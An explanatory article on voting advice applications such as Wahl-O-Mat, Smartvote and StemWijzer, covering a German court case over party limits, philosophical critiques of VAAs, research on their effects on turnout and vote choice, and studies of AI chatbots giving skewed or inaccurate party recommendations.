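Until 2019, Wahl-O-Mat let users compare their answers with at most eight parties at a time. Volt Deutschland, a small party standing in that year's European election, asked the administrative court in Cologne for an urgent order against the limit. The court granted it on 20 May, six days before the election, and the bpb switched the tool off, as DW's *German court bans popular voting advice app* (2019) reported.

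Users could still pick Volt as one of their eight parties. But people who had never heard of a party had little reason to pick it, and unless they did, they could not find out whether it suited them. According to Bäcker (2020), in *Parteienrecht im Spiegel der Rechtsprechung*, a review of German case law on political parties, the court found that the limit in practice put smaller and lesser-known parties at a disadvantage. This interfered at least indirectly with their constitutional right to equal opportunities, and the court saw no justification for it. The ruling explicitly departed from the court's earlier decisions.

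Wahl-O-Mat was not meant to recommend a party through a ranked table. The judges accepted that aim but no longer saw why it required users to choose up to eight parties in advance. The bpb had also said it was technically unable to change the software to include significantly more parties, which the court found "not sufficiently credible", according to DW.

The case ended in a court settlement, and the bpb committed to making the change. The bpb's *Auskunft nach dem Informationsfreiheitsgesetz (IFG)* (2019), a reply to a freedom of information request, confirmed this a month after the order and put the cost of the proceedings up to the settlement at about €4,800. The applicant had also asked for any expert report showing that the change was technically impossible. The bpb replied that "technical" referred to the tool's educational concept, developed over many years, and not to its software,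 so the limit was an editorial decision.

Earlier editions had gone further and left some parties out. For a Bavarian edition, the bpb relied on two legal opinions that its criteria for exclusion were appropriate. The parties it left out could answer seven questions on a separate website. As a state body, the bpb has to treat parties equally, while a newspaper that builds its own tool is freer to choose which ones to show.

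### Mirror or diorama

A page could include every party, mark every near-tie and still give a misleading picture of the election. The philosophers Fossen and van den Brink object to the idea that a VAA is a mirror in which users see their own place in the political landscape. Their post *When using Voter Advice Applications, citizens should be aware...*, based on their 2015 article *Electoral Dioramas*, cites a British tool that promised "No spin. No bias. Just facts." On the mirror view, the result's authority comes entirely from the user's own preferences, and the tool adds only neutral information.

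Fossen and van den Brink compare a voting advice application to a diorama, a miniature scene in which someone has chosen and placed every object. The makers of an application have to decide what an election is about, and most decide that it is about concrete policies. They expect voters to have fairly clear and stable opinions but not to know in detail what the parties propose. In the critics' words, such tools treat voters as "vats of policy preferences to be tapped".

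This suits one theory of democracy, the social choice approach, which sees an election as a way of adding up the preferences people already have. Deliberative democrats disagree. They think democracy is mainly about forming and changing preferences through discussion, and that preferences are a good guide to policy only if people have thought them through. A match takes an opinion formed in eight seconds and one formed over eight years as equally good evidence of what the user wants. Fossen developed this comparison further with Joel Anderson in *What's the Point of Voting Advice Applications?*

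On a contestatory view, democracy also depends on people being able to challenge the agenda. In 2006 a Dutch anarchist collective made this point with "stemijzer" ("voting crowbar"), a rival to StemWijzer that asked about subjects the mainstream tools had left out, such as NATO membership and free public transport.

Policy is also only part of what voters consider. Two parties may both promise shorter hospital waiting lists when only one could deliver them. A voter may agree with a party's answers but not trust its leader to keep to them. Where no party wins a majority, the vote also helps decide who governs with whom. Where small parties rarely win seats, voters may choose the better of two likely winners over a party that is closer to their views but has no chance of winning.

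### Designs for other views of democracy

A deliberative tool would give reasons before a result. Users might answer a statement, read arguments for and against it with party names removed, and then answer again. The page could show which answers had changed and which the user still doubted, and show the ranking later or omit it. The Dutch chatbots that offer arguments next to each statement already do part of this.

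Existing tools already let people revise their answers. The designers of Kieskompas told Verboom and colleagues that users often go back to see whether a small change moves them on the map. Sliders make this easier, but someone who adjusts an answer to get closer to a party is learning about the formula and has not necessarily reconsidered the issue. Reconsidering an issue also takes time, and most participants in the Danish study chose not to read even the parties' own reasons.

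A tool built on the contestatory view would let users challenge the questionnaire. It could publish the statements its editors rejected, accept proposals for new ones, and offer "this is the wrong question" as an answer. It could also keep a few statements on which all the parties agree, and list separately the issues on which no party shares the user's view, which a ranking can't show.

### What a better page can fix

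The makers of these tools can reply that they never claimed to cover everything. The bpb (2019) describes Wahl-O-Mat as a starting point for learning more about the issues and the parties' positions. The makers of a Belgian tool told users that its advice reflects one important aspect of a voter's world. Fossen and van den Brink praise them for saying so, ask developers to be open about their choices, and do not think the criticism invalidates VAAs as such.

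Builders can also argue that voters need the most help with policy. People can judge from television whether party leaders seem honest or capable, but few will compare a dozen manifestos.

The Danish data support the first reply for most users, but less strongly for those who depend most on the tool. Only 25% of the sample said their main reason for using a VAA was to find out whom to vote for. Among people with no interest in politics, the figure was 46%, and Jensen and colleagues expect such users to focus on the advice. A disclaimer may do little for people who look only at the advice.

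Some omissions are easy to repair. A page can explain why its makers chose these statements, and link to a party's voting record for users who doubt the party's promises. It could also let tactical voters narrow the comparison to the parties they think can win. The tool should not do this for them, because hiding parties with poor poll ratings would recreate the disadvantage that the Cologne court objected to.

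Coalitions are harder to account for, because a match with one party doesn't show how close the voter is to the government that party would join. Suppose a voter has an 80% match with a party that has 10 seats and plans to govern with a party that has 40 seats and a 30% match. Weighted by seats, the voter's average match with this coalition is 40%. A second party has a 70% match and 35 seats, and would govern with a party that has 15 seats and a 60% match, which gives an average of 67%. The voter's second choice might lead to a government much closer to their views. A page could show this calculation, but its designers would have to predict the seats and the partners, and coalition policy is rarely an average of what the parties wanted.

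Competence and trust are hard for any matching tool to account for. On policy, the tool compares the user's opinions with the parties' positions, which the user may not know. Parties have no comparable positions on being trustworthy. If users rated their trust in each party and the tool added this to the score, it would only return their own judgement to them as part of a percentage. The tool could use outside evidence, such as the share of promises each party has kept, but its makers would then have to decide how many kept promises outweigh a disagreement on taxes.

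The objection about unfinished preferences also remains. A better page can encourage people to think again, but the formula treats hasty and considered answers the same. A tool could drop the ranking and show only how each party answered and why. Users would then have to weigh the issues themselves, which many came to the tool to avoid.

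## Effects on vote choice, turnout and knowledge

After using a VAA, some people might vote who otherwise wouldn't have, some might choose a different party, and others might only learn where the parties stand. Researchers have looked for these effects for about twenty years. Most early studies found large effects, but later studies with better designs found smaller ones or none. Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers chose to measure.

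### Why the effects are hard to measure

The simplest way to measure the effect on turnout is to ask users. In a survey of Smartvote users from 2007, about 40% said the tool had positively influenced their decision to vote. Fivaz and Nadig extrapolated this to 150,000 people, or 6% of Swiss voters. Germann and Gemenis (2019), in *Getting out the Vote with Voting Advice Applications*, object that people judge their own behaviour poorly and that users chose whether to answer the survey. Those who answered were probably more enthusiastic than the rest, and both problems are likely to inflate the estimate.

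Comparing users with non-users avoids asking people to explain their own behaviour, but people choose whether to use a VAA, and those interested in politics are more likely both to use one and to vote anyway. In a hypothetical group of 2,000 people, half are interested in politics. Of the interested half, 90% vote and 50% use a VAA. Of the other half, 50% vote and 10% use a VAA. Even if the tool has no effect, turnout is 83% among the 600 users and 64% among the 1,400 non-users.

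Researchers can reduce this bias through matching, which compares users only with non-users who resemble them in traits such as age, education and political interest. Germann and Gemenis did this for the Swiss election of 2007 and estimated that Smartvote accounted for about 1.2 percentage points of turnout. But matching only removes differences that the survey recorded. For example, someone whose partner often talks about politics may be more likely both to use a VAA and to vote, and the survey may not have included a question about such conversations.

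An experiment deals with self-selection by leaving the choice to chance. In the usual design, researchers encourage a random half of their sample to use a VAA and compare the two halves after the election. They can't force the first half to use the tool, though, or prevent the second half from using it. In a Swiss experiment by Pianzola, Trechsel and colleagues, 83% of the encouraged group used a VAA, but so did 69% of the control group, according to Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues, in *Do Voting Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects?*

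This pulls the estimate towards zero. If using the tool made people 5 points more likely to vote, turnout in the two Swiss groups would differ by only 0.7 points (5 × 0.14). Researchers can divide the difference by 0.14 to recover the effect on users, but this also multiplies the random error by about seven. The result applies only to people who use a VAA because a researcher asked them to, who may react differently from people who look for one themselves.

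Most experiments also rely on people's own reports of whether and how they voted. If a VAA makes some people feel they should have voted, they may say they did when they didn't.

### Twenty-two studies together

*Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Voting Advice Applications* (Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz, 2021) combines 55 effects from 22 studies with 73,673 participants in nine countries. It reports the effects on turnout and vote choice as odds ratios. The odds of voting are the chance of voting divided by the chance of not voting, so a person with an 80% chance has odds of 4. An odds ratio of 2 means users' odds are twice those of non-users, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. The table shows 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

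| Outcome | All studies | Experiments only |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout | 1.87 (1.50 to 2.33) | 1.24 (0.90 to 1.72) |
| Change in vote choice | 1.44 (1.16 to 1.78) | 1.04 (0.87 to 1.25) |

The percentage-point difference implied by an odds ratio depends on the rate among non-users. If 50% of non-users change their vote, their odds are 1. An odds ratio of 1.44 then puts the odds for users at 1.44, which means 59% of them change their vote. If only 20% of non-users change their vote, the odds are 0.25 for non-users and 0.36 for users, so about 26% of users change theirs. For turnout, if 70% of non-users vote, an odds ratio of 1.87 would mean that 81% of users vote.

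These effects are large for a few minutes on a website, but self-selection can easily produce them. In the example with 2,000 people, where the tool had no effect, the odds ratio for turnout is still 2.8.

The estimated effects are much smaller in the experiments. A ratio of 1.04 would raise the share of people who change their vote from 20% to 20.6%, and a ratio of 1.24 would raise turnout from 70% to 74%. Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz describe the experimental estimates as fairly precise, but that description fits vote choice better than turnout, where the interval runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 10. Each estimate comes from only five effects.

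The averages for all studies also depend on fewer research projects than the number of effects suggests. Studies by Diego Garzia and his co-authors make up 64% of the weight in the turnout average, and two studies that each covered several elections make up 89% of the weight in the vote choice average.

Comparing VAAs with other ways of getting people to vote helps show whether these estimates are plausible. Experiments find that door-to-door canvassing raises turnout among the people it reaches by about 0.8 percentage points in Europe and 2.5 in the United States. Some survey-based research implies that VAAs raised turnout across the entire Dutch electorate by 4.4 points in 2006 and 6.8 in 2012. Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz doubt that all such estimates are equally plausible, given how briefly people use the tools.

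### Encouraging people to use a tool

Munzert, Barberá and colleagues (2020) ran one of the experiments in the meta-analysis during the German federal election campaign of 2017. They encouraged a random part of their sample to use a VAA, and about 65% of this group did so, compared with 29% of the control group. The odds ratio was 0.96 for turnout (979 participants) and 1.22 for a changed vote (923 participants). Neither differed significantly from 1. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.71 to 2.11. If 20% of people would have changed their vote without the tool, that interval corresponds to between 15% and 35% changing it with the tool.

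Frese, Hix and Lachat (2025), in *Quality Not Quantity*, tried to solve the problem of small samples by running the same kind of experiment with 6,501 people in Germany, Italy and France before the European elections of June 2024. They asked half to use EuroMPmatch, a VAA that takes the parties' positions from votes in the European Parliament, and surveyed everyone again after the election. They found no significant effect on turnout, on knowledge of EU parties and policies, or on the share of people who switched parties, which was about 18% in both groups.

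Frese and colleagues say their experiments could detect differences between the groups as small as 0.1 standard deviations, which is nearly 4 percentage points for vote switching. But only about 40% of the encouraged group used the tool, so it would need an effect of about 10 points on users to produce a 4-point difference between the groups. The experiments are good evidence against large effects on users, but they could easily have missed an effect of 3 or 4 points.

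### A tool that arrived canton by canton

The spread of Smartvote lets researchers study turnout without asking people whether they voted. The tool covered five cantonal elections between 2003 and 2006 and 19 between 2015 and 2018. In *Do Voting Advice Applications Change Political Behavior?*, Benesch, Heim and colleagues (2023) used official results from 135 elections in 23 cantons between 1995 and 2018. They compared how voting changed in cantons that had just introduced Smartvote with how it changed over the same period in cantons that had not. If turnout fell by one percentage point in the first group and two in the second, the estimated effect of Smartvote would be to raise turnout by one point.

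In surveys after federal elections, Smartvote users reported turnout 16.9 percentage points higher than non-users did. But the cantonal results showed no significant effect on turnout. Lukas Schmid, an economist and one of the researchers, told the Swiss research magazine Horizons that this suggests Smartvote users are already inclined to vote.

Even a sizeable effect on users would change turnout across a whole canton only slightly. Smartvote issued about 17 recommendations for every 100 voters. Suppose one voter in six used it, and one in ten of those would otherwise have stayed at home. Turnout would then be 45% instead of about 44.3%, a difference that could be hard to distinguish from the normal variation between elections. The Swiss data therefore make a big rise in turnout unlikely, but they are weaker evidence against a small one.

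Smartvote changed how people filled in their ballots. Swiss voters can replace candidates on a party's list with candidates from other parties. After Smartvote became available, more voters altered their ballots, and those who did made more changes, mainly by adding candidates from other parties. This makes sense because Smartvote ranks candidates without regard to party. The parties' vote shares did not change significantly, and Benesch and colleagues suggest that the main parties gained about as many votes from these changes as they lost.

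### A changed vote and a better-matched vote

The official results can't show whether voters were close on policy to the candidates they added. Most studies of vote choice have the same limitation. Of the 21 effects on vote choice in the meta-analysis, 16 measure whether people voted for a different party than at the previous election, and the other five measure whether they changed their minds during the campaign. Neither measure shows whether the new party suits the voter better.

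Counting how many people switch parties can also hide an effect. Suppose a VAA leads five users in a hundred to switch, while five others who would have switched stay because the tool confirms their choice. The advice has changed ten people's votes, but the number of switches is the same as it would have been without the VAA. To detect this, researchers need to know which advice each user received and which advice the people in the control group would have received.

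#### Asking before or after the result

Researchers can get this information by running the experiment inside a real VAA. They ask a random half of its users how likely they are to vote for each party before showing them their result, and ask the other half afterwards. Both halves have answered the statements, so the researchers know everyone's match scores.

*Do voting advice applications affect party preferences?* reports six such experiments from 2019, five before the European elections in Bulgaria, Greece, Romania, Spain and the United Kingdom, and one before the British general election. The samples ranged from about 1,700 people in Bulgaria to more than 21,000 in the United Kingdom. In all six, users who had seen their result moved towards parties with a high match score and away from those with a low one. A good match raised the likelihood of voting for a party by 0.25 to 0.5 points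 on a scale from 0 to 10.

This is good evidence that people react to the advice, and it comes from people who chose to use the tool. But it covers only the first minute or so after the result appears. The other half of the users then see their results too, which leaves no control group to follow until election day.

#### Following people to election day

Germann and colleagues designed an experiment for the British general election of 2024. They surveyed about 3,350 people and sent a random half to a voting advice application called WhoGetsMyVote. These participants needed a code from the result page to finish the survey and get paid, so nearly all of them completed the tool. The control group answered the same 25 policy statements in the survey but saw no result. The table shows how much the advice changed people's attitudes to their top match.

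| Effect on the top match | Right after use | Three days later | After the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close it seems on policy (0–10) | +1.2 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Likelihood of ever voting for it (0–10) | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| People voting for it or intending to (percentage points) | +3.7 | +3.0 | +1.6 |

All these effects are statistically significant except the one on actual votes. But among people who were undecided before using the tool, the share who voted for their top match was 6.7 percentage points higher than in the control group. Among those who had already decided, the effect was practically zero.

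When Germann and colleagues analysed the same data in the usual way, by counting vote switches, they found no effect, even among undecided voters. Some of the earlier experiments may have missed real effects because they used this method.

In an analysis of about 29,000 ordinary users of the public version of WhoGetsMyVote, seeing the result raised the likelihood of voting for the top match by only about half as much as it did in the survey. Germann and colleagues think the paid survey participants were more attentive. If so, the 6.7-point estimate for undecided voters may overstate the effect on people who use a VAA on their own.

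#### First place against second place

Frese and colleagues took another approach to the question of better-matched votes. They studied EuroMPmatch users whose two closest parties had nearly equal scores, comparing the party that just made first place with the one that just missed it. Being first raised a party's chance of getting the user's vote by 2 to 6 percentage points. When they narrowed the comparison to much smaller score gaps, the estimate became too imprecise to be statistically significant. They found no similar jumps at other, arbitrary points in the ranking for people in the control group.

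They conclude that VAA users switch parties no more often than other people, but are more likely to switch to a party that is close to them. The comparison supports this only in part, because when two parties are almost tied, a voter who moves from the second to the first is hardly better matched than before. The comparison shows most clearly that being ranked first attracts votes. The effect was stronger when the top two parties differed clearly in ideology, which suggests that users cared about more than the order.

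If first place attracts votes, the design choices behind the ranking affect election results. In the slider study, a shorter answer scale changed the top match of 27% of users, which would be 270,000 people in a tool with a million users. If the European estimate applies to them, between 5,000 and 16,000 would vote for a different party because of the shorter scale.

#### More willing to vote, but not for closer parties

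A large experiment in Cyprus found almost the opposite result to the British one. Ioannidis (2025), in *The power of alignment*, used Choose4Cyprus, the country's best-known VAA, in the last days before the May 2021 parliamentary election. The 17,349 participants made up nearly 4% of the electorate. Some reported their voting plans before seeing any result. The others did so after seeing either a ranked list of parties or one of three political maps.

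Of the participants who saw no result before answering, 63.3% planned to vote, compared with 74.1% of those who saw the ranked list. The maps had smaller effects. The list also raised the share who named a party when asked which they would choose if they had a second vote, from 42.3% to 54.7%.

But seeing their result, whether as a list or as any of the maps, had no significant effect on how close a party people chose for their real vote. Ioannidis found the same with several other methods. People who had seen the list did, however, name closer parties for their hypothetical second vote.

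Even with random assignment, the groups in the comparison of real votes are not quite comparable. The comparison can only include people who named a party, and the advice changed how many people planned to vote, so some who chose a party after seeing the list would not have chosen one without it. If these people tended to pick parties further from their views than the others did, their choices could have hidden a modest improvement.

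### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement on turnout comes from differences in research design. The large effects come mainly from comparisons of users with non-users, and mostly disappear in experiments and in official results. One exception besides Cyprus is an Italian experiment by Garzia, Trechsel and De Angelis, cited by Benesch and colleagues, in which VAA users reported turnout 10.7 points higher.

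The Cypriot result needs another explanation, because a test of the public version of the British VAA used nearly the same design and found no effect on turnout. One difference is that only 63% of the Cypriot control group planned to vote, which left plenty of room for turnout to rise. British people who sign up for surveys or look for a VAA probably vote at much higher rates. Cyprus also had record abstention that year and many small parties, so some people may have been staying at home because no party seemed to suit them.

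The rise in Cyprus may also have been temporary. Ioannidis measured only what people planned right after they saw their result, and some may have changed their minds before election day. In Britain, people with little interest in politics were more inclined to vote immediately after using the tool, but the increase had disappeared when the researchers asked them again a few days later.

Germann and Gemenis suggest that spending time on a VAA may remind people that they are expected to vote. If answering the statements is enough to remind them, the experiments in Cyprus and Britain would both miss any resulting effect on turnout, because their control groups answered the statements too.

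The effect of VAAs on vote choice probably depends on the electoral system. British voters elect one member per constituency, so many who like a small party vote for a larger one that can win. About 14% of the British sample said they had voted tactically. When Germann and colleagues counted these voters' preferred parties instead of the ones they voted for, the effect on voting for the top match rose from 1.6 to 3 points and became statistically significant. They expect VAAs to influence more votes in countries with proportional representation.

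The evidence from such countries is mixed. Tromborg and Jensen, in *The Effects of VAA Advice on Voters*, describe the effects in two experiments on a major Danish news site as "surprisingly large". In Cyprus, which also has proportional representation, the advice did not change people's first choice. The measures used may explain part of the difference. A rise of half a point on a scale from 0 to 10 is large enough to detect in the six experiments from 2019, but it rarely changes which party a person likes best.

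### Who follows the advice

Undecided voters have the most reason to follow the advice, and the British experiment suggests they do. The 2019 experiments give weaker evidence of this. At the British general election, undecided users and users with little interest in politics both reacted more strongly than others. So did undecided users in Spain and users with little interest in politics in Greece. But only six of the 30 tests for differences between groups of users were significant, and one or two would be significant by chance even if all users reacted alike. The researchers found no sign that young people were easier to influence. Education made a difference only in Bulgaria, where graduates reacted more strongly.

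People also seem to follow the advice mainly when they already like the party it names. In *Voters can be influenced by voter advice websites*, Wall, Krouwel and Vitiello studied Kieskompas users at the 2010 Dutch election and found that they were considerably more likely to vote for a party if the tool recommended it, but only if they were already strongly considering it. The sample did not represent all voters, and the study was not an experiment. Still, the finding fits the British data, in which people who had already decided did not change their vote.

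The advice can also lead voters to consider more parties. In Cyprus, more people named a second party after seeing their result. In the Swiss experiment by Pianzola and colleagues, using Smartvote strengthened people's intention to vote for their favourite party and increased the number of parties they considered, according to Benesch and colleagues. A VAA may therefore widen a voter's choice for a while before any vote changes, and a study that ends at the next election would miss this.

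### What users learn

VAAs compare users with the parties, but there is surprisingly little evidence that users learn where the parties stand. Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz found only four studies of this, with an average correlation of 0.09 between using a VAA and knowing the parties' positions. The confidence interval just includes zero, and the largest study found a slightly negative relationship. The German experiment of 2017 found a statistically significant correlation of 0.13, but that accounts for less than 2% of the differences in knowledge between people.

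The studies' results probably differ partly because they test different kinds of knowledge. The German experiment tested whether people could link parties to policies. Frese and colleagues tested knowledge of facts from EuroMPmatch several weeks after people had used it, and found no effect. Germann and colleagues asked how close each party was to the participant's own views, and found a clear effect that lasted past the election. Since most users look at little besides the ranking, they could easily remember which party came first without knowing its policies.

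Remembering the ranking may not count as knowledge. Germann and colleagues treat it as a better understanding of where the parties stand, but their measure only shows that people's impressions moved towards the tool's ranking, which would happen even if the ranking were wrong. If the tool had used another distance rule, it would have ranked a different party closest to some of the same people.

How a tool presents its content also seems to affect what users learn. Garzia and colleagues describe a large experiment by Matthieu, Jacobs and colleagues with young people in Flanders. A standard VAA did not improve their knowledge of the parties' positions, but a version made for young people did. Builders who want to teach first-time voters may therefore need to write a version for them.

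The tool may influence people with less education through what they learn from it. Wurthmann, Hagemann and Marschall studied this with data from the 2021 German federal election. In Garzia and colleagues' summary of the results, education had no direct effect on whether Wahl-O-Mat motivated people to vote or changed their choice. But people with low or medium education learned more about the parties' positions, and those who learned more were more likely to vote, to reconsider their choice or to feel confirmed in it. *Low education, high effects?*, which examines the same question, makes clear that people themselves attributed these effects to Wahl-O-Mat, so the study has the same weakness as the early surveys.

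### Polarisation and changes of opinion

A VAA might also affect how people see the parties they oppose. For example, someone may find that a party they have always disliked agrees with them on half of the statements. Garzia and colleagues report a field experiment with Smartvote around the 2023 Swiss election on ideological polarisation (how far apart people are politically) and affective polarisation (how much they dislike the other side). They found partial evidence that using Smartvote was associated with less polarisation. It is too early to say whether this lasts, or whether it would happen in a country with only two large parties, where the results are less surprising to users.

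All these studies treat the user's opinions as fixed and test whether the vote moves towards them, but voters can also change their opinions to fit their vote. During the Cypriot presidential campaign of 2023, candidates filled in a VAA on television. Ioannidis and Triga, as summarised by Garzia and colleagues, compared voters' answers before and after the broadcasts. For one candidate, voters' answers moved closer to the candidate's own. For other candidates, the effects were mixed, and some voters moved further away. When voters adopt a candidate's answers, their match with that candidate improves, but the tool has not helped them find a candidate who shares their earlier views.

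## Asking an AI chatbot which party to vote for

Instead of filling in a questionnaire, a voter can describe their views to ChatGPT, Gemini or another chatbot and ask which party fits them best. Chatbots run on large language models, programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. If a VAA gives odd advice, outsiders can check its statements, party positions and formula, but a chatbot has no such parts to look up.

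### What replaces the questionnaire

With a chatbot, the user decides which issues to bring up. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) describes this as an advantage, because the makers of a VAA have to decide in advance which issues matter. But a person who mentions only immigration may get a match on immigration alone, unless the chatbot asks about other issues.

A chatbot takes party positions from the model's training data or from web pages it finds when asked. Without web search, it has no information about what a party promised after the training data ended.

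Nobody has set a rule for how a chatbot measures the distance between a user's answers and a party's positions. In the five-statement example from the first section, three parties are each the top match under a different basic rule. A chatbot given those answers might name any of the three, and it might weigh large disagreements differently in the next conversation. If the user asks for reasons, the chatbot generates a plausible explanation that may not describe how it chose the party.

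The same question can also produce different answers, because chatbots usually pick their words with some randomness. Suppose a chatbot names party A in 70% of conversations about a given set of views and party B in the other 30%. Two people with those views then get the same advice 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A VAA gives both people the same result, unless it breaks ties at random.

### How many people ask

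Estimates of how many people use AI for election information depend heavily on the question asked. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a report by researchers at Princeton, cites a Pew survey that found 8% of US adults had used AI for election-related information, and a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center that found 40%. Neither figure shows how many people asked whom to vote for, because "election-related information" could include the opening hours of a polling station.

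The higher figure probably covers a wider range of uses. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which about half of US adults used chatbots and about 42% of those users searched for information with them. So roughly 21% of adults used chatbots to search for information on any subject, about half the share that the other survey found for elections alone.

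A Dutch survey, reported in October by the University of Amsterdam (2025), asked more directly how likely people were to use AI for political advice. Among those aged 18 to 34, 17.2% said they were likely to and another 18.6% said they might. Only 8.4% of those aged 35 to 54 and 5.9% of those aged 55 and over said they were likely to.

Atkinson and Saproza expect chatbots to reach people who would never look for a VAA, because chatbots are already part of apps that millions use every day. They may be right about people with little education or interest in politics. In the Dutch figures, though, chatbot users are young, much like the early users of VAAs.

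### A test with a known answer

We can call a chatbot's advice wrong only if we know what the right advice would have been, and a comparison with one VAA can't establish that. In 2006, StemWijzer and Kieskompas gave identical advice to only 43% of the people who used both, so a chatbot that disagreed with one might have agreed with the other.

The self-match test avoids this problem by giving the chatbot a profile made of one party's own answers. Under any of the three basic rules, no other party can match that profile better, and only a party with identical answers can tie, so the tester doesn't have to decide which rule is right.

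A chatbot could pass this test and still give poor advice. For instance, it might recognise every party's own profile but favour one party among voters who agree with several, though this would be much easier to excuse than failing the test.

Before the 2025 election, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the French chatbot Le Chat 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and asked for voting advice, according to Euronews (2025). The AP's press release, *AP warns* (2025), reports that either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA came first in more than 56% of cases, and in over 80% for one chatbot.

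Fifteen parties had won seats at the previous election, so if every profile had led to its own party, these two would have come first in 2 of 15 cases, or 13%. The AP compared the chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, but with profiles spread evenly over the parties, no reasonable distance rule is likely to put two of them first more than half the time. The farmers' party BBB, the Christian Democratic CDA, the strict Protestant SGP and DENK, a party with many supporters from migrant backgrounds, almost never came first, even when a profile exactly matched their views.

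One of the two favoured parties is on the right and the other is on the left. This suggests the chatbots could identify which side a voter was on, but often named that side's most prominent party.

*Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), by the human rights group Liberties, describes a purer version of the test, run before Hungary's election of April 2026. Researchers took questions from Voksmonitor, a Hungarian VAA, and wrote five sets of beliefs, each matching one party's positions. They gave these to ChatGPT and Gemini and asked either for a party or for a percentage match with every party. They repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 200 conversations. Liberties reports that the chatbots often failed to identify the right party, although there were only five to choose from. The answers sounded confident and balanced even when they changed between runs.

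Researchers in Denmark built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers to a VAA. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers*, a news release about their work, says that the models recommended the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some models never named the Conservatives, the liberal party Venstre or the Denmark Democrats as first choice. An occasional mismatch would not be an error, because a candidate's views can differ from the party's, but it would be odd if none of these voters were closest to any of the three. All three are right of centre, like the favoured Liberal Alliance, so the models may again have distinguished left from right better than they distinguished parties on the same side.

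### Three issues and a formula

Atkinson and Saproza tested how well a model advises real voters, whose views rarely match any one party exactly. In a survey taken after the 2025 German federal election, 6,022 voters had placed themselves on three scales: taxes versus social services, immigration, and climate protection versus economic growth. They had also rated the importance of each issue from 1 to 5. The researchers gave these answers to Google's Gemini 3 Flash in files of 20 people and asked which party each person should vote for.

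For comparison, the researchers also matched every voter to a party by city-block distance, which adds up the differences between the voter's and the party's positions, with each difference multiplied by the issue's importance. The party positions came from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey. Gemini named the same party as this formula for just under 70% of voters. StemWijzer and Kieskompas agreed less often in 2006, though using three issues instead of thirty statements makes disagreement less likely.

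When Gemini disagreed with the formula, it mostly recommended a party further to the right. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of the voters, while the formula did so for 19% and 15% had voted for it. Most of the extra recommendations went to people whom the formula matched with the Christian Democrats or the liberal FDP. On the left, Gemini recommended Die Linke to under 2% of voters, compared with the formula's 5%, and recommended the Social Democrats to most of the others whom the formula matched with Die Linke. When Gemini and the formula disagreed, they usually still named parties on the same side of politics.

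Atkinson and Saproza suggest that the model may have seen more text about the AfD, placed the parties differently from the experts, or followed something like the directional model, which favours forceful parties. The last explanation fits only half of the result, since a directional rule should have helped Die Linke as well.

Following Gemini's advice would have given just over half of the voters a party closer to their views on the three issues. More than a third had already voted for the party Gemini named, and about 12% would have ended up with a party further away. The average gain was equivalent to about 1.5 points on the 11-point scale for an issue of the highest importance. Some gain was almost guaranteed, because people choose parties for many reasons and a method based on only three issues will usually find a party that is closer on those three. The formula would, by definition,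 have done at least as well as Gemini for every voter.

### One opinion, several parties

The largest of these experiments took place in Japan in the week before the Lower House election of February 2026 and collected 36,300 answers from five models. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) presented the same 1,100 invented voters to the models on each day of the study. Each profile gave the voter's gender, region and type of area, and in most cases one political opinion, which the voter called their most important. The model had to search the web and choose one of eleven parties.

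All five models recommended the Japanese Communist Party far more often when a profile included a left-leaning opinion than when it included no opinion. The table shows that other parties held the same positions. It compares the rise in Communist recommendations with the parties' answers to a newspaper questionnaire.

| Voter's only opinion | Parties that clearly held this position | Rise in Communist recommendations (percentage points) |
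|---|---|---|
| Against amending the constitution | Communists, Reiwa, Social Democrats | 37 to 98 |
| For phasing out nuclear power | Communists, Reiwa, Social Democrats, Tax Cut Coalition | 28 to 91 |
| For restricting corporate donations | Seven parties, including the far-right Sanseito | 34 to 100 |
| For closer relations with China | Innovation, Social Democrats | 0 to 60 |

A profile with only one opinion can match several parties equally well. On the constitution, a VAA would show a three-way tie, and if it broke the tie at random, each of the three parties would get a third of the voters. In some cases, the models chose the same party almost every time. On China, two of the models made a clearer mistake. They matched a voter who wanted closer relations with the Communists, who had answered "neither", even though other parties wanted closer relations.

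Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to the sources the models could access. The Communist Party has an open website with its newspaper, *Akahata*, while major Japanese news outlets block the programs that collect pages for AI companies. The party's site was among the most cited. When the researchers asked the models to sort web addresses into news media and public relations, the models often classed party pages as news.

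Their follow-up weakens this explanation. In March 2026 they tested four stronger models with and without web search. Left-leaning opinions raised Communist recommendations by 56 points with search and 60 without for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, by 46 and 40 for Grok 4.20, and by 43 and 42 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. But the effect shrank substantially without search in two of the older models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Search results therefore explain at most part of the pattern. The open website may still matter if companies used it as training data, but the experiment didn't test this.

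### Whether the tools know the parties' positions

Wahl.Chat and WAHLWEISE, two German AI tools built for elections, look up passages in the parties' manifestos and have a language model write an answer from them. In *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools*, Dormuth, Franke and colleagues (2025) asked both tools where five parties stood on the 38 statements of Wahl-O-Mat, then compared the replies with the parties' own answers.

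This check has a much firmer benchmark than most because it concerns facts about the parties, not the choice of a distance rule. Wahl.Chat's replies differed from the parties' answers in 25% of cases and were the exact opposite in 5.5%. WAHLWEISE's replies differed in 54%. For instance, it said the Social Democrats took no clear position on continued military support for Ukraine, although their manifesto explicitly promised it.

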